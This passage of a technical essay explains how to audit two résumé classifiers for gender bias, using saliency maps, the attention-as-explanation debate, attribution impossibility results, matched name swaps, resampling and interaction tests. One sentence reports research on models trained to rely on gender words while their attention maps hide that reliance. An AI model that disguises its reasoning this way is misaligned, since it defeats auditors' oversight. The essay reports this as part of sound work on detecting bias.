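They drew a rectangle over the necktie area and measured how much of the saliency fell inside it before and after each repair. They made their main maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers while keeping its total constant. Threshold optimisation, which adjusts only the cut-offs, left the maps unchanged but did change decisions, since accuracy fell as the correlation in the training data grew. Fine-tuning the network with a fairness objective reduced the saliency on the necktie. Methods that suppress a concept inside the network also reduced it, and shifted saliency most visibly from the necktie to the face in the averaged maps. The conclusions were the same with hats instead of neckties, and with integrated gradients.

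Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that improving fairness also moves saliency away from a protected attribute, and vice versa. Threshold optimisation is an exception because it changes only the cut-offs and not the network, so the maps were certain to stay the same, as they acknowledge. The results for the other repairs were not certain in advance, but they come from one architecture and one collection of faces, and the protected attribute was a necktie or hat, not gender itself. If a vendor says it has removed a bias but the maps haven't moved, the auditor should ask whether only the cut-offs changed.

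### The dispute over attention as explanation

The examples so far keep the map fixed and vary the computation, but the map can change just as easily while the output stays the same. In the first example, classifier A gives the three words the values 0, 1 and 2 and scores 1.3. With attention weights of 0.35, 0 and 0.65 it would also score 1.3, although "repaired" would no longer appear in the map.

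Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used this freedom to argue against reading attention maps as reasons. They worked mostly with LSTMs that had one attention layer on top. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read a text word by word, and they were common before transformers. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions.

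Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37 for a recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlation is lower in the recurrent network because it mixes information from the whole text into each position before the attention layer. The weight on the position of "waste" then also applies to information from other words. Transformers with many layers mix positions in a similar way, so by the middle of the network a weight on the name's position may not be a weight on the name.

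"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether changing a model's attention weights changes its output. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed it. The paper also searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", with practically the same prediction. In some cases changing the weights did change the output, as when a network recognised diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are decisive.

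Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights prove less than they seem to. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Film reviews average 179 tokens and the model predicts only one number for each, so it is unsurprising that some other weighting gives the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the standard of proof, because finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false ("Existence does not entail exclusivity").

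They then ran stricter tests. In one, they fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the models. On two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The models hardly needed attention there, so those tasks can't be used to determine whether attention explains anything. In another test, they trained eight models from different random seeds to measure how much attention varies with the seed alone. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights for those cases less impressive.

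In their most relevant test for comparing two models, they trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the first one's. On film reviews, one such model reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their maps averaged about 0.58 on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier. So two trained models can have nearly the same outputs and very different maps.

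But the two sets of weights were not equally useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple network that processes each word in isolation and uses the weights to set how much each word counts. On film reviews, the network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights. With weights from a model trained to produce different ones, it reached 0.700, worse than the 0.863 it reached with equal weights. The original weights contained information about the words that the alternatives lacked. On one of the four tasks, telling acute from chronic anaemia, the two sets did equally well.

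After Wiegreffe and Pinter published an early version of their argument as a blog post, Jain and Wallace revised their paper to concede that the attention component might assign the alternative weights a low likelihood, and that a prediction can have several plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what the model actually did. They also concede that their own results should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one faithful explanation of a decision. A summary of their work on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that how faithfully attention explains a decision varies with the task and dataset.

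The reply fairly defends attention as a source of clues, but it doesn't justify inferring equal computations from equal maps. That inference requires the map to determine the computation, which neither side claims. Kadem and Zheng describe how researchers then moved from viewing attention to removing heads and measuring how much performance dropped. They recount a 2019 experiment in which Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important for the task. Two classifiers could therefore match in their high-attention heads but differ in the heads that most affect their output.

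The mismatch can also be deliberate. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports on models trained to rely on gender words while their attention maps barely show those words.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Several saliency methods come with mathematical guarantees, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these guarantees don't help answer the common question of how a model's output would respond to a small change in one input.

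The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output over several baselines). Linear here means that when a model just adds up one function per input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, have both properties.

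The core of the problem already appears with a single input. If $x = 2$ and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the score at $F(2) - F(0)$. Take these two invented models:

$$F_A(x) = \max(0,\; x - 1), \qquad F_B(x) = \min(x,\; 3 - x)$$

$F_A$ and $F_B$ are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x = 2$, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both models. But if $x$ rises to 2.2, the output of $F_A$ rises to 1.2 and the output of $F_B$ falls to 0.8. A score of 0 also doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the input. The model $F(x) = \min(x,\; 2 - x)$ is 0 at the baseline and at $x = 2$, so its input gets a score of 0, although the output changes as fast as the input near $x = 2$.

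Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for models with many inputs under two assumptions:

1. The input can vary over a range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood that the question is about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

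Then for any attribution score and any behaviour near the current input, the class contains a model with both. The theorem follows in a few steps. Suppose an auditor wants to tell models whose output rises with an input from models whose output falls, and looks only at the attribution score. Choose one rising and one falling model with the same score. The auditor sees the same number in both cases, so the chance of answering "rising" is the same for both. If that chance is 0.8, the auditor is right 80% of the time about the rising model and 20% of the time about the falling one. In general, if $p$ and $q$ are the auditor's worst-case chances of being right about rising and falling models,

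$$p + q \le 1$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than random guessing. The same bound applies to distinguishing a model that responds to an input from one that ignores it.

This result concerns the worst case in a large class of models. Integrated gradients might still be reliable for comparing two particular classifiers, since training might favour models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different seeds and compared the behaviour inferred from the scores with the networks' actual behaviour when the inputs were changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data,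 but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was severe because it concerned single pixels.

The theorem still allows most attribution methods to describe a linear model correctly. It also allows a plain gradient to be reliable for small enough changes, because the gradient isn't tied to a distant baseline. And it doesn't limit what an auditor can learn by running the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a model with ten inputs, whose output can't change faster than they do, about 20,000 runs detect a dependence with over 90% probability and no false alarms. For one input, their formula gives a 92% probability of detection after five runs.

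*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. In job applications, for example, a first name and "captain of the women's rowing team" both indicate gender, and two equally accurate classifiers may rank them in opposite orders. The auditor should therefore be cautious about drawing conclusions from which of the two a map highlights.

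Finding the effect of a name swap is easier than the task in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because the auditor compares two specific inputs rather than a range of values. Integrated gradients can give the effect exactly if the auditor uses Mark's application as the baseline for Maria's. All other words then get a score of zero, so by completeness the name gets the whole difference, $F(\text{Maria}) - F(\text{Mark})$. Running the model once on each application gives the same number without a map.

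## Testing both models on matched names and genders

If an auditor runs a classifier on Maria's application and then on the same application under Mark's name, the difference in score is the exact effect of swapping those two names. But the names differ in more than gender. Maria is common in Spanish-speaking families, for instance, so a classifier that marked down Hispanic applicants would mark her down too. To learn about gender, the auditor needs to run both classifiers on the same set of many name pairs, chosen so that the other differences cancel out across the set.

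### Choosing the names

A name-gender pair is two inputs that differ only in that one has a name typical of women and the other a name typical of men. With only one name per gender, anything peculiar to a name, such as a famous bearer, would look like an effect of gender. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) used 470 first names from US Social Security and voter records, including ambiguous ones, and sorted them into ten groups by the share of bearers who are female. The ambiguous names help test whether gender drives a score. If it does, the score should change fairly steadily from the most masculine names to the most feminine ones, a pattern that a few odd names wouldn't produce.

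If the female and male names differ in ethnicity, an ethnic gap can look like a gender gap. Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered yes to applicants with distinctively Black names 3.01 percentage points more often than to those with distinctively White names, and to women 0.84 points more often than to men. If 65% of the women and 35% of the men on an auditor's list had distinctively Black names, the ethnic gap would add about 0.3 × 3.01 ≈ 0.9 points to the women's advantage, roughly doubling it. Gao and colleagues avoided this by comparing men and women only within the same ethnic group.

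Age is harder to match. In the United States, the name Linda suggests an older applicant than Emma, so a model that prefers younger applicants would appear to prefer whichever gender has the more recent names on the list. An and colleagues left age out because they couldn't find enough data to use first names as a stand-in for it. Social Security counts of names by year of birth can be used to roughly match age, by pairing names that were popular in the same decades.

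The last two properties to match are how common a name is and how many tokens it has. Models may represent rare names less reliably, so if the women's names are rarer, the swap mixes gender with rarity. Names matched on frequency can still differ in token count. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names against the tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) of 12 language models. A tokenizer might keep Emily whole but split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee". Among 7,469 fairly common names, 49.8% of the men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of the women's. After adjusting for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for men's names. The share was 12.1% for names typical of Black women and 64.8% for names typical of White men.

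Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether splitting a name into several tokens is associated with a difference inside the model. They paired 200 single-token names with names of two or three tokens from the same gender and ethnic group, matched for frequency and length among other things. At an intermediate layer of three models, they measured how strongly each name led the model towards adjectives such as "excellent" or "lacking". The single-token and split names differed systematically in hiring, lending and two other settings. This doesn't prove that the splitting causes the difference, since nobody outside the developers knows how often each name occurred in the training data. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) had already studied token count and demographic associations as separate influences on how a model treats a name.

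Two models may have different tokenizers, so a pair of names matched on token count in classifier A can be one token against two in classifier B. Part of the difference between the classifiers would then come from their tokenizers. Each of the 12 vocabularies that Nayeem and Rafiei examined contained between 4,998 and 20,020 of the names as single tokens, but only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. The simplest solution is to keep only names that are single tokens in both models. That leaves out many rarer names, so the auditor should also run a second set in which both names of each pair have two tokens in both models.

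### Templates, occupations and controls

The names go into templates, texts with a gap for the name. With only one template, the auditor can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of the wording. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. But asking the model to rate applicants rather than rank them had an effect comparable to the demographic ones. An auditor should therefore use several wordings and more than one answer format, and give both models the same ones.

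The templates also need both stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations. A model that favours whichever gender is more typical of each job would look biased towards men if tested only on mechanics, and towards women if tested only on nurses. Occupations can also change which gender a model infers from a name. An and colleagues asked four models whether a person was male or female, with and without mentioning their occupation. Mentioning a job mostly held by women made the answer "female" more likely, and mentioning one mostly held by men made it less likely. The shift was larger for ambiguous names than for strongly gendered ones, so the main test should use strongly gendered names.

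A neutral control shows how much each name contributes to a difference between the two. In An and colleagues' test, the control replaced the occupation with the word "person". For names, the obvious control is an application without one. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used nameless résumés this way and found that some models reacted to any gendered name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job lower with either a male or a female name than with none. One Claude model rated a well-qualified applicant for a human resources job higher with either. A DeepSeek model raised its ratings for the same résumé only when the name was female. Without the nameless version, an auditor would see no gender gap in the first two cases and might conclude that the name has no influence.

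Swapping names within a gender, such as Mark for Peter, also helps. If that changes the score as much as swapping Mark for Maria does, the model is sensitive to names in general and the auditor has no evidence of a gender effect.

Besides the name, an application may contain other gender cues, such as "she" or a mention of a women's rowing team. The auditor has to decide whether to change those too, because they can reinforce the gender cue in the name.

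### The swap effect and the contrast between models

For classifier $m$, let $S_m(n, t)$ be the score $z_{\text{invite}} - z_{\text{reject}}$ when template $t$ contains name $n$. For pair $i$, with the male name $g_i$ and the female name $f_i$ in template $t_i$, the swap effect is

$$d_{m,i} = S_m(g_i, t_i) - S_m(f_i, t_i)$$

A positive value means that the classifier favours the man. The average over all pairs, $D_m$, is the classifier's mean swap effect. The between-model contrast is the difference of the two means:

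$$C = D_B - D_A$$

Suppose classifier A has a mean swap effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.02, and classifier B has 0.31 with a standard error of 0.04. (The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from testing a sample instead of all possible names and templates.) The contrast is 0.31 − 0.02 = 0.29. If the two errors are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.04^2} \approx 0.045$$

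and a 95% interval is 0.29 ± 1.96 × 0.045, or about 0.20 to 0.38. The classifiers differ in how they treat the names, whatever their maps look like.

The errors probably aren't independent, because both classifiers run on the same names and templates. If an unusual name raises the swap effect in both, the errors are positively correlated and partly cancel in the contrast. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 0.035 and the interval narrows to about 0.22 to 0.36. The auditor can avoid guessing the correlation by computing $d_{B,i} - d_{A,i}$ for each pair and estimating the standard error from these differences.

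A common mistake is to test each model separately and conclude that they differ because only one result is statistically significant. Suppose the mean swap effect is 0.06 for model A and 0.10 for model B, each with a standard error of 0.04. Only B's effect is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.057 if the errors are independent, so there is no evidence that the models differ.

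Logits are again the better scale when the provider discloses them. A swap effect of 0.31 in logits raises a 50% chance of an invitation to about 58%, but a 95% chance only to about 96%. In the gender audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes to 91% of applications and Claude 3 Haiku to 25%, so their gaps in percentage points aren't fully comparable. As with the saliency maps, the auditor should also divide each swap effect by the spread of that model's scores.

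### Why names as well as templates must be resampled

An auditor with 10 names per gender and 200 templates can build 2,000 pairs, but these aren't 2,000 independent observations. Each name appears in 200 of them, and if a model happens to dislike "Gary", all 200 are affected. Suppose scores vary between names of the same gender with a standard deviation of $\sigma_N = 0.1$, and the swap effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of $\sigma_T = 0.3$. With $N$ names per gender and $T$ templates, the standard error of the mean swap effect is roughly

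$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_N^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.01}{10} + \frac{0.09}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

An analysis that accounts only for the templates would give a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.021$, less than half the real one. Even with 20,000 templates, the real standard error would stay near 0.045, because the auditor would still have only ten names per gender.

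The bootstrap is a simple way to include both sources of error. The auditor randomly samples names from the original list with replacement, so some names repeat and others are left out, and samples the templates the same way. The auditor then recomputes $D_A$, $D_B$ and $C$ from the resulting pairs, using the same draw for both models, and repeats the sampling and calculation a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the $C$ values.

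Gao and colleagues bootstrapped the job postings but not the names, so their intervals show how the results might vary with other postings and the same lists of names. This limitation probably matters little for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by a large margin (interval 5.48 to 6.12 points). Gemma-4-31B favoured women by only 0.18 points (interval 0.03 to 0.34), and a different choice of names could easily remove that effect.

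How to treat occupations depends on why the auditor chose them. If the auditor picked a few that matter to the employer, it makes sense to keep them fixed and report each one. If they are meant to represent occupations in general, they are a sample too, so the bootstrap should resample them.

### When the average hides opposite effects

The mean swap effect can be near zero even when individual effects are large, because they can cancel out. For example, An and colleagues took 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, with names and gendered pronouns already removed. They inserted each of 470 names in turn and asked Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini to name the person's occupation, which took more than 3.5 million prompts per model.

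For each name, they measured how often the model recognised the right occupation. Their bias coefficient is the correlation, across names, between this rate and how feminine the name is. A positive coefficient means the model recognises, say, dietitians more often when they have feminine names.

| Occupation | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.35 |
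| DJ | −0.38 | 0.31 |
| Physician | −0.14 | −0.53 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.70 |
| Average of all 28 occupations | 0.02 | −0.04 |

Both models have strong and mostly stereotypical gender biases for individual occupations, but on average neither has a bias and the two hardly differ. In one biography of a pastor, Llama answered "pastor" for Luis and Logan but "journalist" for Alejandra and Margarete. The models differ most clearly for DJs, whom Llama recognises better under masculine names and Mistral under feminine ones. However, a correlation measures how consistently the recognition rate follows the gender of the name, and even a very consistent trend can be small, so an auditor would need the recognition rates themselves to compare the size of the effects.

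For the two résumé classifiers, the auditor should therefore compute the contrast for each occupation as well as overall, and correct for the number of comparisons. The auditor can also subtract the mean swap effect in jobs mostly held by women from the mean swap effect in jobs mostly held by men. This difference is large for a model that favours the typical gender in each job, even if the overall mean is zero.

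Effects can also cancel within an occupation. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash had a gender gap of only 0.03 percentage points, but it gave the man and the woman different answers in 3,759 of 48,048 pairs (7.8%), choosing the man in 1,873 and the woman in 1,886. Gemma-4-31B had a larger, statistically significant gap, yet its answers differed in only 2.3% of pairs. Gemini's decisions were therefore more likely to depend on the name, although its smaller gap would make it look fairer. The audit didn't swap names within a gender, so it doesn't show whether gender changed these decisions or whether another name of the same gender would have changed them too.

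Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern in a less direct use of language models. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under names that varied by race and gender. The facts stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language varied subtly with the name, mostly at the extremes of the distribution and especially in open-source models. When another model made hiring decisions from the evaluative summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions instead of harming one group. They warn that conventional fairness audits might miss this instability. An auditor can look for it by reporting the average absolute swap effect alongside the same average for swaps within a gender.

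### Pairs with different pronouns

Scoring the two halves of a pair separately can be just as misleading as averaging. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that translate English into Italian, where most nouns for professions have a masculine and a feminine form. The two sentences in each pair differ only in a pronoun, as in "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A model gets credit for this pair only if it chooses the right form of "librarian" both times.

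The OPUS-MT model chose the right form in 55.7% of sentences where the pronoun fitted the stereotype and in 34.2% where it didn't, but it got both sentences right in only 6.12% of pairs. It mostly chose the same gender for a profession whatever the pronoun, so it usually got only one of the two right. The other two models, NLLB-200 and mBART, got both right in 30.24% and 38.45% of pairs.

In OPUS-MT and mBART, most of the correct pairs involved professions typical of women (82% and 62%, respectively). None of the three models used the feminine form for a mechanic referred to as "she". An audit with professions of only one stereotype would have given a quite different estimate of how much these models use the pronoun.

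Manna and colleagues also mapped the attention from each profession noun to the pronoun. In OPUS-MT, one head in the second layer stood out, while the other two models had at least two such heads in deeper layers. They caution that these weights don't establish that the pronoun causes the translation. The maps are also hard to compare because each one averages only over the pairs that its own model got right, so the three maps cover different sentences.

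### Reading gender from inside the models

Models represent the gender of a name internally, so An and colleagues tried to measure that representation directly instead of running the millions of prompts. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", collected each word's internal vectors in thousands of Wikipedia sentences, and computed the direction along which the two words of a pair differ most. They then used a name's position along this direction to measure how strongly the model represents the name as feminine.

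The measure captures gender, but less well than asking the models directly. Across the 470 names, its correlation with the real share of people with that name who are female was 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Mistral-7B. Asking the models whether a person with that name was male or female gave correlations of 0.87 and 0.91, respectively.

The gender direction was less reliable for detecting bias. For each occupation, An and colleagues correlated the names' positions along this direction with the probability the model gave to the correct occupation. Across occupations, the rank correlation between this internal coefficient and the bias coefficient from the models' answers was 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. In Llama, the internal coefficient for nurses was only 0.12, while the bias coefficient was 0.66. For accountants, the internal coefficient was −0.42, which suggests a clear advantage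 for masculine names, but the bias coefficient was only −0.10. An auditor relying on the internal coefficient would have missed the bias about nurses and reported a doubtful one about accountants.

An and colleagues conclude that using internal gender representations to detect bias remains difficult. Two résumé classifiers could represent the gender of names equally well and still differ in whether they use it. To find out which components produce the effect, the auditor has to change the models' internal values. That later work has to explain the difference in behaviour found with the matched names.

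### Two checkpoints or two recipes

The contrast of 0.29 compares two particular checkpoints, which are copies of the models' weights saved at some point in training. It doesn't show that B's architecture or training data caused the difference, because swap effects, like maps, can vary between runs of the same training recipe.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made this point with an older model, BERT. They trained it 25 times with the same recipe, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the training texts. Then they tested each model for gender bias in coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences covered 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. They scored bias as the correlation, across occupations, between a model's preference for one gender and the actual share of women or men in the job.

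They trained five coreference models on top of each BERT and averaged their results. Accuracy was nearly the same for all seeds, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Someone who compared one of the lowest runs with one of the highest might have attributed the difference in bias to architecture, although both runs used the same one.

To check that this wasn't noise from the coreference training, Sellam and colleagues took five of the BERTs and trained 25 coreference models on each. Seed 0 had a bias score of 0.368 and seed 1 had 0.571, a difference of 0.203 with a p-value of 0.009. They singled out seed 1 after looking at the results, so the p-value is somewhat too low. The difference between these two checkpoints still seems real, but it isn't evidence about the training recipe they share.

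Their resampling method, the Multi-Bootstrap, extends the bootstrap to training runs. Each round draws a random sample of seeds and a random sample of test examples, both with replacement, and averages the score over them. How it draws the seeds depends on the comparison:

- If every model in one group starts from a model in the other group, as when developers train existing checkpoints a little further, the method draws the same seeds for both groups. Differences between the starting points then cancel.
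- If the two groups come from separate training runs, it draws their seeds independently.

Sellam and colleagues used both versions to test whether training on sentences with randomly swapped pronouns reduces gender bias. When they trained the existing BERTs further on such sentences, the average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261. The paired version gave a p-value of 0.001, so the extra training reduced bias reliably across seeds.

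They also trained 25 new models on such sentences from the start. The bias score was lower still, at 0.192 compared with 0.256 for the first remedy in this analysis, but the p-value was 0.132. The p-value dropped to 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and to 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, so ignoring either source of variation would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

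Later work also found that bias scores vary between runs, but it interprets the variation differently. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Performance was largely stable, but the gender-bias scores varied a lot. The researchers suspect that this reflects unreliable benchmarks, with too few or poorly written test items, more than real differences in bias. An auditor with several runs can check this by splitting the names and templates into two halves. If the same runs are the most biased in both halves, the runs really differ.

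Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned each model on the same data with three different seeds and found moderate variation in cognitive bias scores. The scores averaged over seeds agreed well with those of the fully fine-tuned models.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured how much the training seed affects comparisons between groups of people. They fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the runs' error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, so a developer would have considered them interchangeable. On recordings of Black speakers, the error rates differed by 4.68 points. The usual interval, which comes from resampling the recordings for a single run, was only 1.76 points wide. For gender, however, the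 seed mattered much less than how strongly the model compresses the audio, a design choice they varied on purpose.

They turn the spread between runs into a rule of thumb. If a measure has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across training runs, two recipes with one run each have to differ by more than

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

before the difference exceeds what seeds alone would usually produce. Suppose the swap effect of the résumé classifiers has a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs. The threshold is then 0.33, and the contrast of 0.29 falls short of it. With five runs of each recipe, the threshold for the difference between their averages would be about 0.15. Ginjala and colleagues warn that a standard deviation estimated from six runs makes such thresholds accurate only to an order of magnitude.

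Whether the auditor needs the extra runs depends on the claim. An employer choosing between two finished classifiers will use exactly those checkpoints, so the interval from 0.20 to 0.38 is enough to judge whether they treat names differently. If the vendor retrains classifier B next year, the employer has to test it again. A researcher who wants to attribute the difference to B's architecture or training data needs several training runs of both classifiers. Where only one checkpoint of each exists, as with most commercial models, the evidence supports claims only about those two checkpoints.

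## Testing whether the highlighted parts are needed together or separately

Matched names show whether a classifier reacts to a cue, but not how it combines that cue with the rest of the application. Suppose two classifiers both highlight "Python" and "team lead". One might invite only applicants who mention both, while the other invites anyone who mentions at least one. The classifiers would make opposite decisions about an applicant who mentions only one, even though their maps can be identical for an application that mentions both.

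### The same map for "both" and "either"

Let $x_1$ be 1 if an application contains "Python" and 0 otherwise, and define $x_2$ the same way for "team lead". An output of 1 means "invite".

$$F_A = x_1 x_2, \qquad F_B = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

Both classifiers output 1 when both words are present and 0 when both are absent. With two words there are only two orders in which to add them, so the Shapley value of "Python" is

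$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

In classifier A, adding "Python" to an empty application changes nothing, but adding it after "team lead" raises the output by 1. In classifier B, adding "Python" raises the output by 1 if the application is empty and changes nothing if "team lead" is already there. Averaged over these two cases, "Python" gets one half in both classifiers, and so does "team lead".

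Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline give the same scores. On the straight line to the real input, both inputs equal $\alpha$, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = \alpha$ in A and $1 - x_2 = 1 - \alpha$ in B:

$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Deleting words separates the two classifiers. It also separates them from a third, $F_C = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, which has the same map again:

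| Classifier | Both words | Only "Python" | Only "team lead" | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B (needs either) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C (adds them up) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction in the last column is

$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

The interaction is positive when two words have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, negative when one makes the other redundant, and zero when their effects add up. With two inputs, a word's Shapley value is its effect on its own plus half the interaction. That gives 0 + ½ in A, 1 − ½ in B and ½ + 0 in C. The map shows ½ in all three cases, but the auditor needs to see the word's own effect and the interaction separately.

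Occluding one word at a time misses redundant cues like those in B, so the auditor also has to delete both words together. If any one of three words is enough, deleting two of them still changes nothing. Checking every combination is practical for a handful of highlighted words but not for a whole text or picture.

Trained networks and real saliency methods are messier than this. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers on artificial data whose labels follow logical rules, so they knew which inputs each label depends on. A single false input is enough to make an AND rule false, and a single true input is enough to make an OR rule true. Otherwise, all the rule's inputs matter. Schwenke and Atzmueller also added irrelevant inputs and checked whether any input needed for the label scored below the highest-scoring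 irrelevant one.

This happened often with all 14 saliency methods, even in networks with perfect test accuracy. Integrated gradients did best, with this mistake in 26% of cases (averaged over the two classes), compared with 45% for a common version of SHAP, 46% for Grad-CAM and 48% for attention. Many methods did worse when a label depended on all the inputs of a rule than when one input was enough, while the reverse tended to be true of Grad-CAM. Some of these mistakes may come from the networks. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that an irrelevant input can slightly change a network's score even when the network always gives the right answer.

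They argue for scoring pairs of inputs, because a single score per input doesn't capture how inputs interact. In one test, they averaged each method's scores over the dataset and used the averages as weights in a simple classifier to predict the network's outputs. With attention, the classifier predicted 60% of outputs correctly from single scores and 76% from pairwise scores. For two other transformer methods, the gain was about two percentage points or less. For two words, the auditor can skip the saliency method and measure the interaction directly from four outputs.

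### When the name and the pronoun both indicate gender

An application that mentions Maria may also contain "she". If a classifier needs only one of these cues to treat the applicant as a woman, an auditor who changes Maria to Mark but leaves "she" in place will find a swap effect of zero, even if the classifier marks women down.

The remedy is to score four versions of each application: one with Mark and "he", one with only the name swapped, one with only the pronoun swapped, and one with both swapped. Let $d_{\text{name}}$, $d_{\text{pronoun}}$ and $d_{\text{both}}$ be the drops in score from the Mark-and-"he" version. The interaction is

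$$I = d_{\text{both}} - d_{\text{name}} - d_{\text{pronoun}}$$

All four invented classifiers below lower the score by 0.6 when both cues are female:

| Classifier | Name swapped | Pronoun swapped | Both swapped | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two cues | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Needs one female cue | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Needs two female cues | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Follows the pronoun if there is one | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

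The effect of changing the name is $d_{\text{name}}$ when the pronoun is "he" and $d_{\text{both}} - d_{\text{pronoun}}$ when it is "she". These effects are 0.6 and 0 for the classifier that needs one female cue, and 0 and 0.6 for the classifier that needs two. An auditor who swaps names only in women's applications would therefore miss the first classifier's bias, and one who swaps them only in men's applications would miss the second's.

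The classifier that follows the pronoun has an interaction of zero and no name effect with either pronoun, but it might still use the name when there is no pronoun. To find out, the auditor needs a version that avoids pronouns, for instance by repeating "the applicant". Further cues, such as a women's rowing team, also need to be varied in combination with the others, so three cues with two options each require eight versions.

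In versions with Maria and "he", a classifier may react to the mismatch between name and pronoun. Suppose it ignores gender but lowers the score by 0.3 whenever the two disagree. Then $d_{\text{name}}$ and $d_{\text{pronoun}}$ are both 0.3, $d_{\text{both}}$ is 0, and the interaction is −0.6, the same as for the classifier that needs one female cue. Here we can detect the reaction to the mismatch because $d_{\text{both}}$ is 0, but a real classifier might react to both the mismatch and a single female cue. Comparing Maria with Mark in the version without pronouns helps to separate the two effects.

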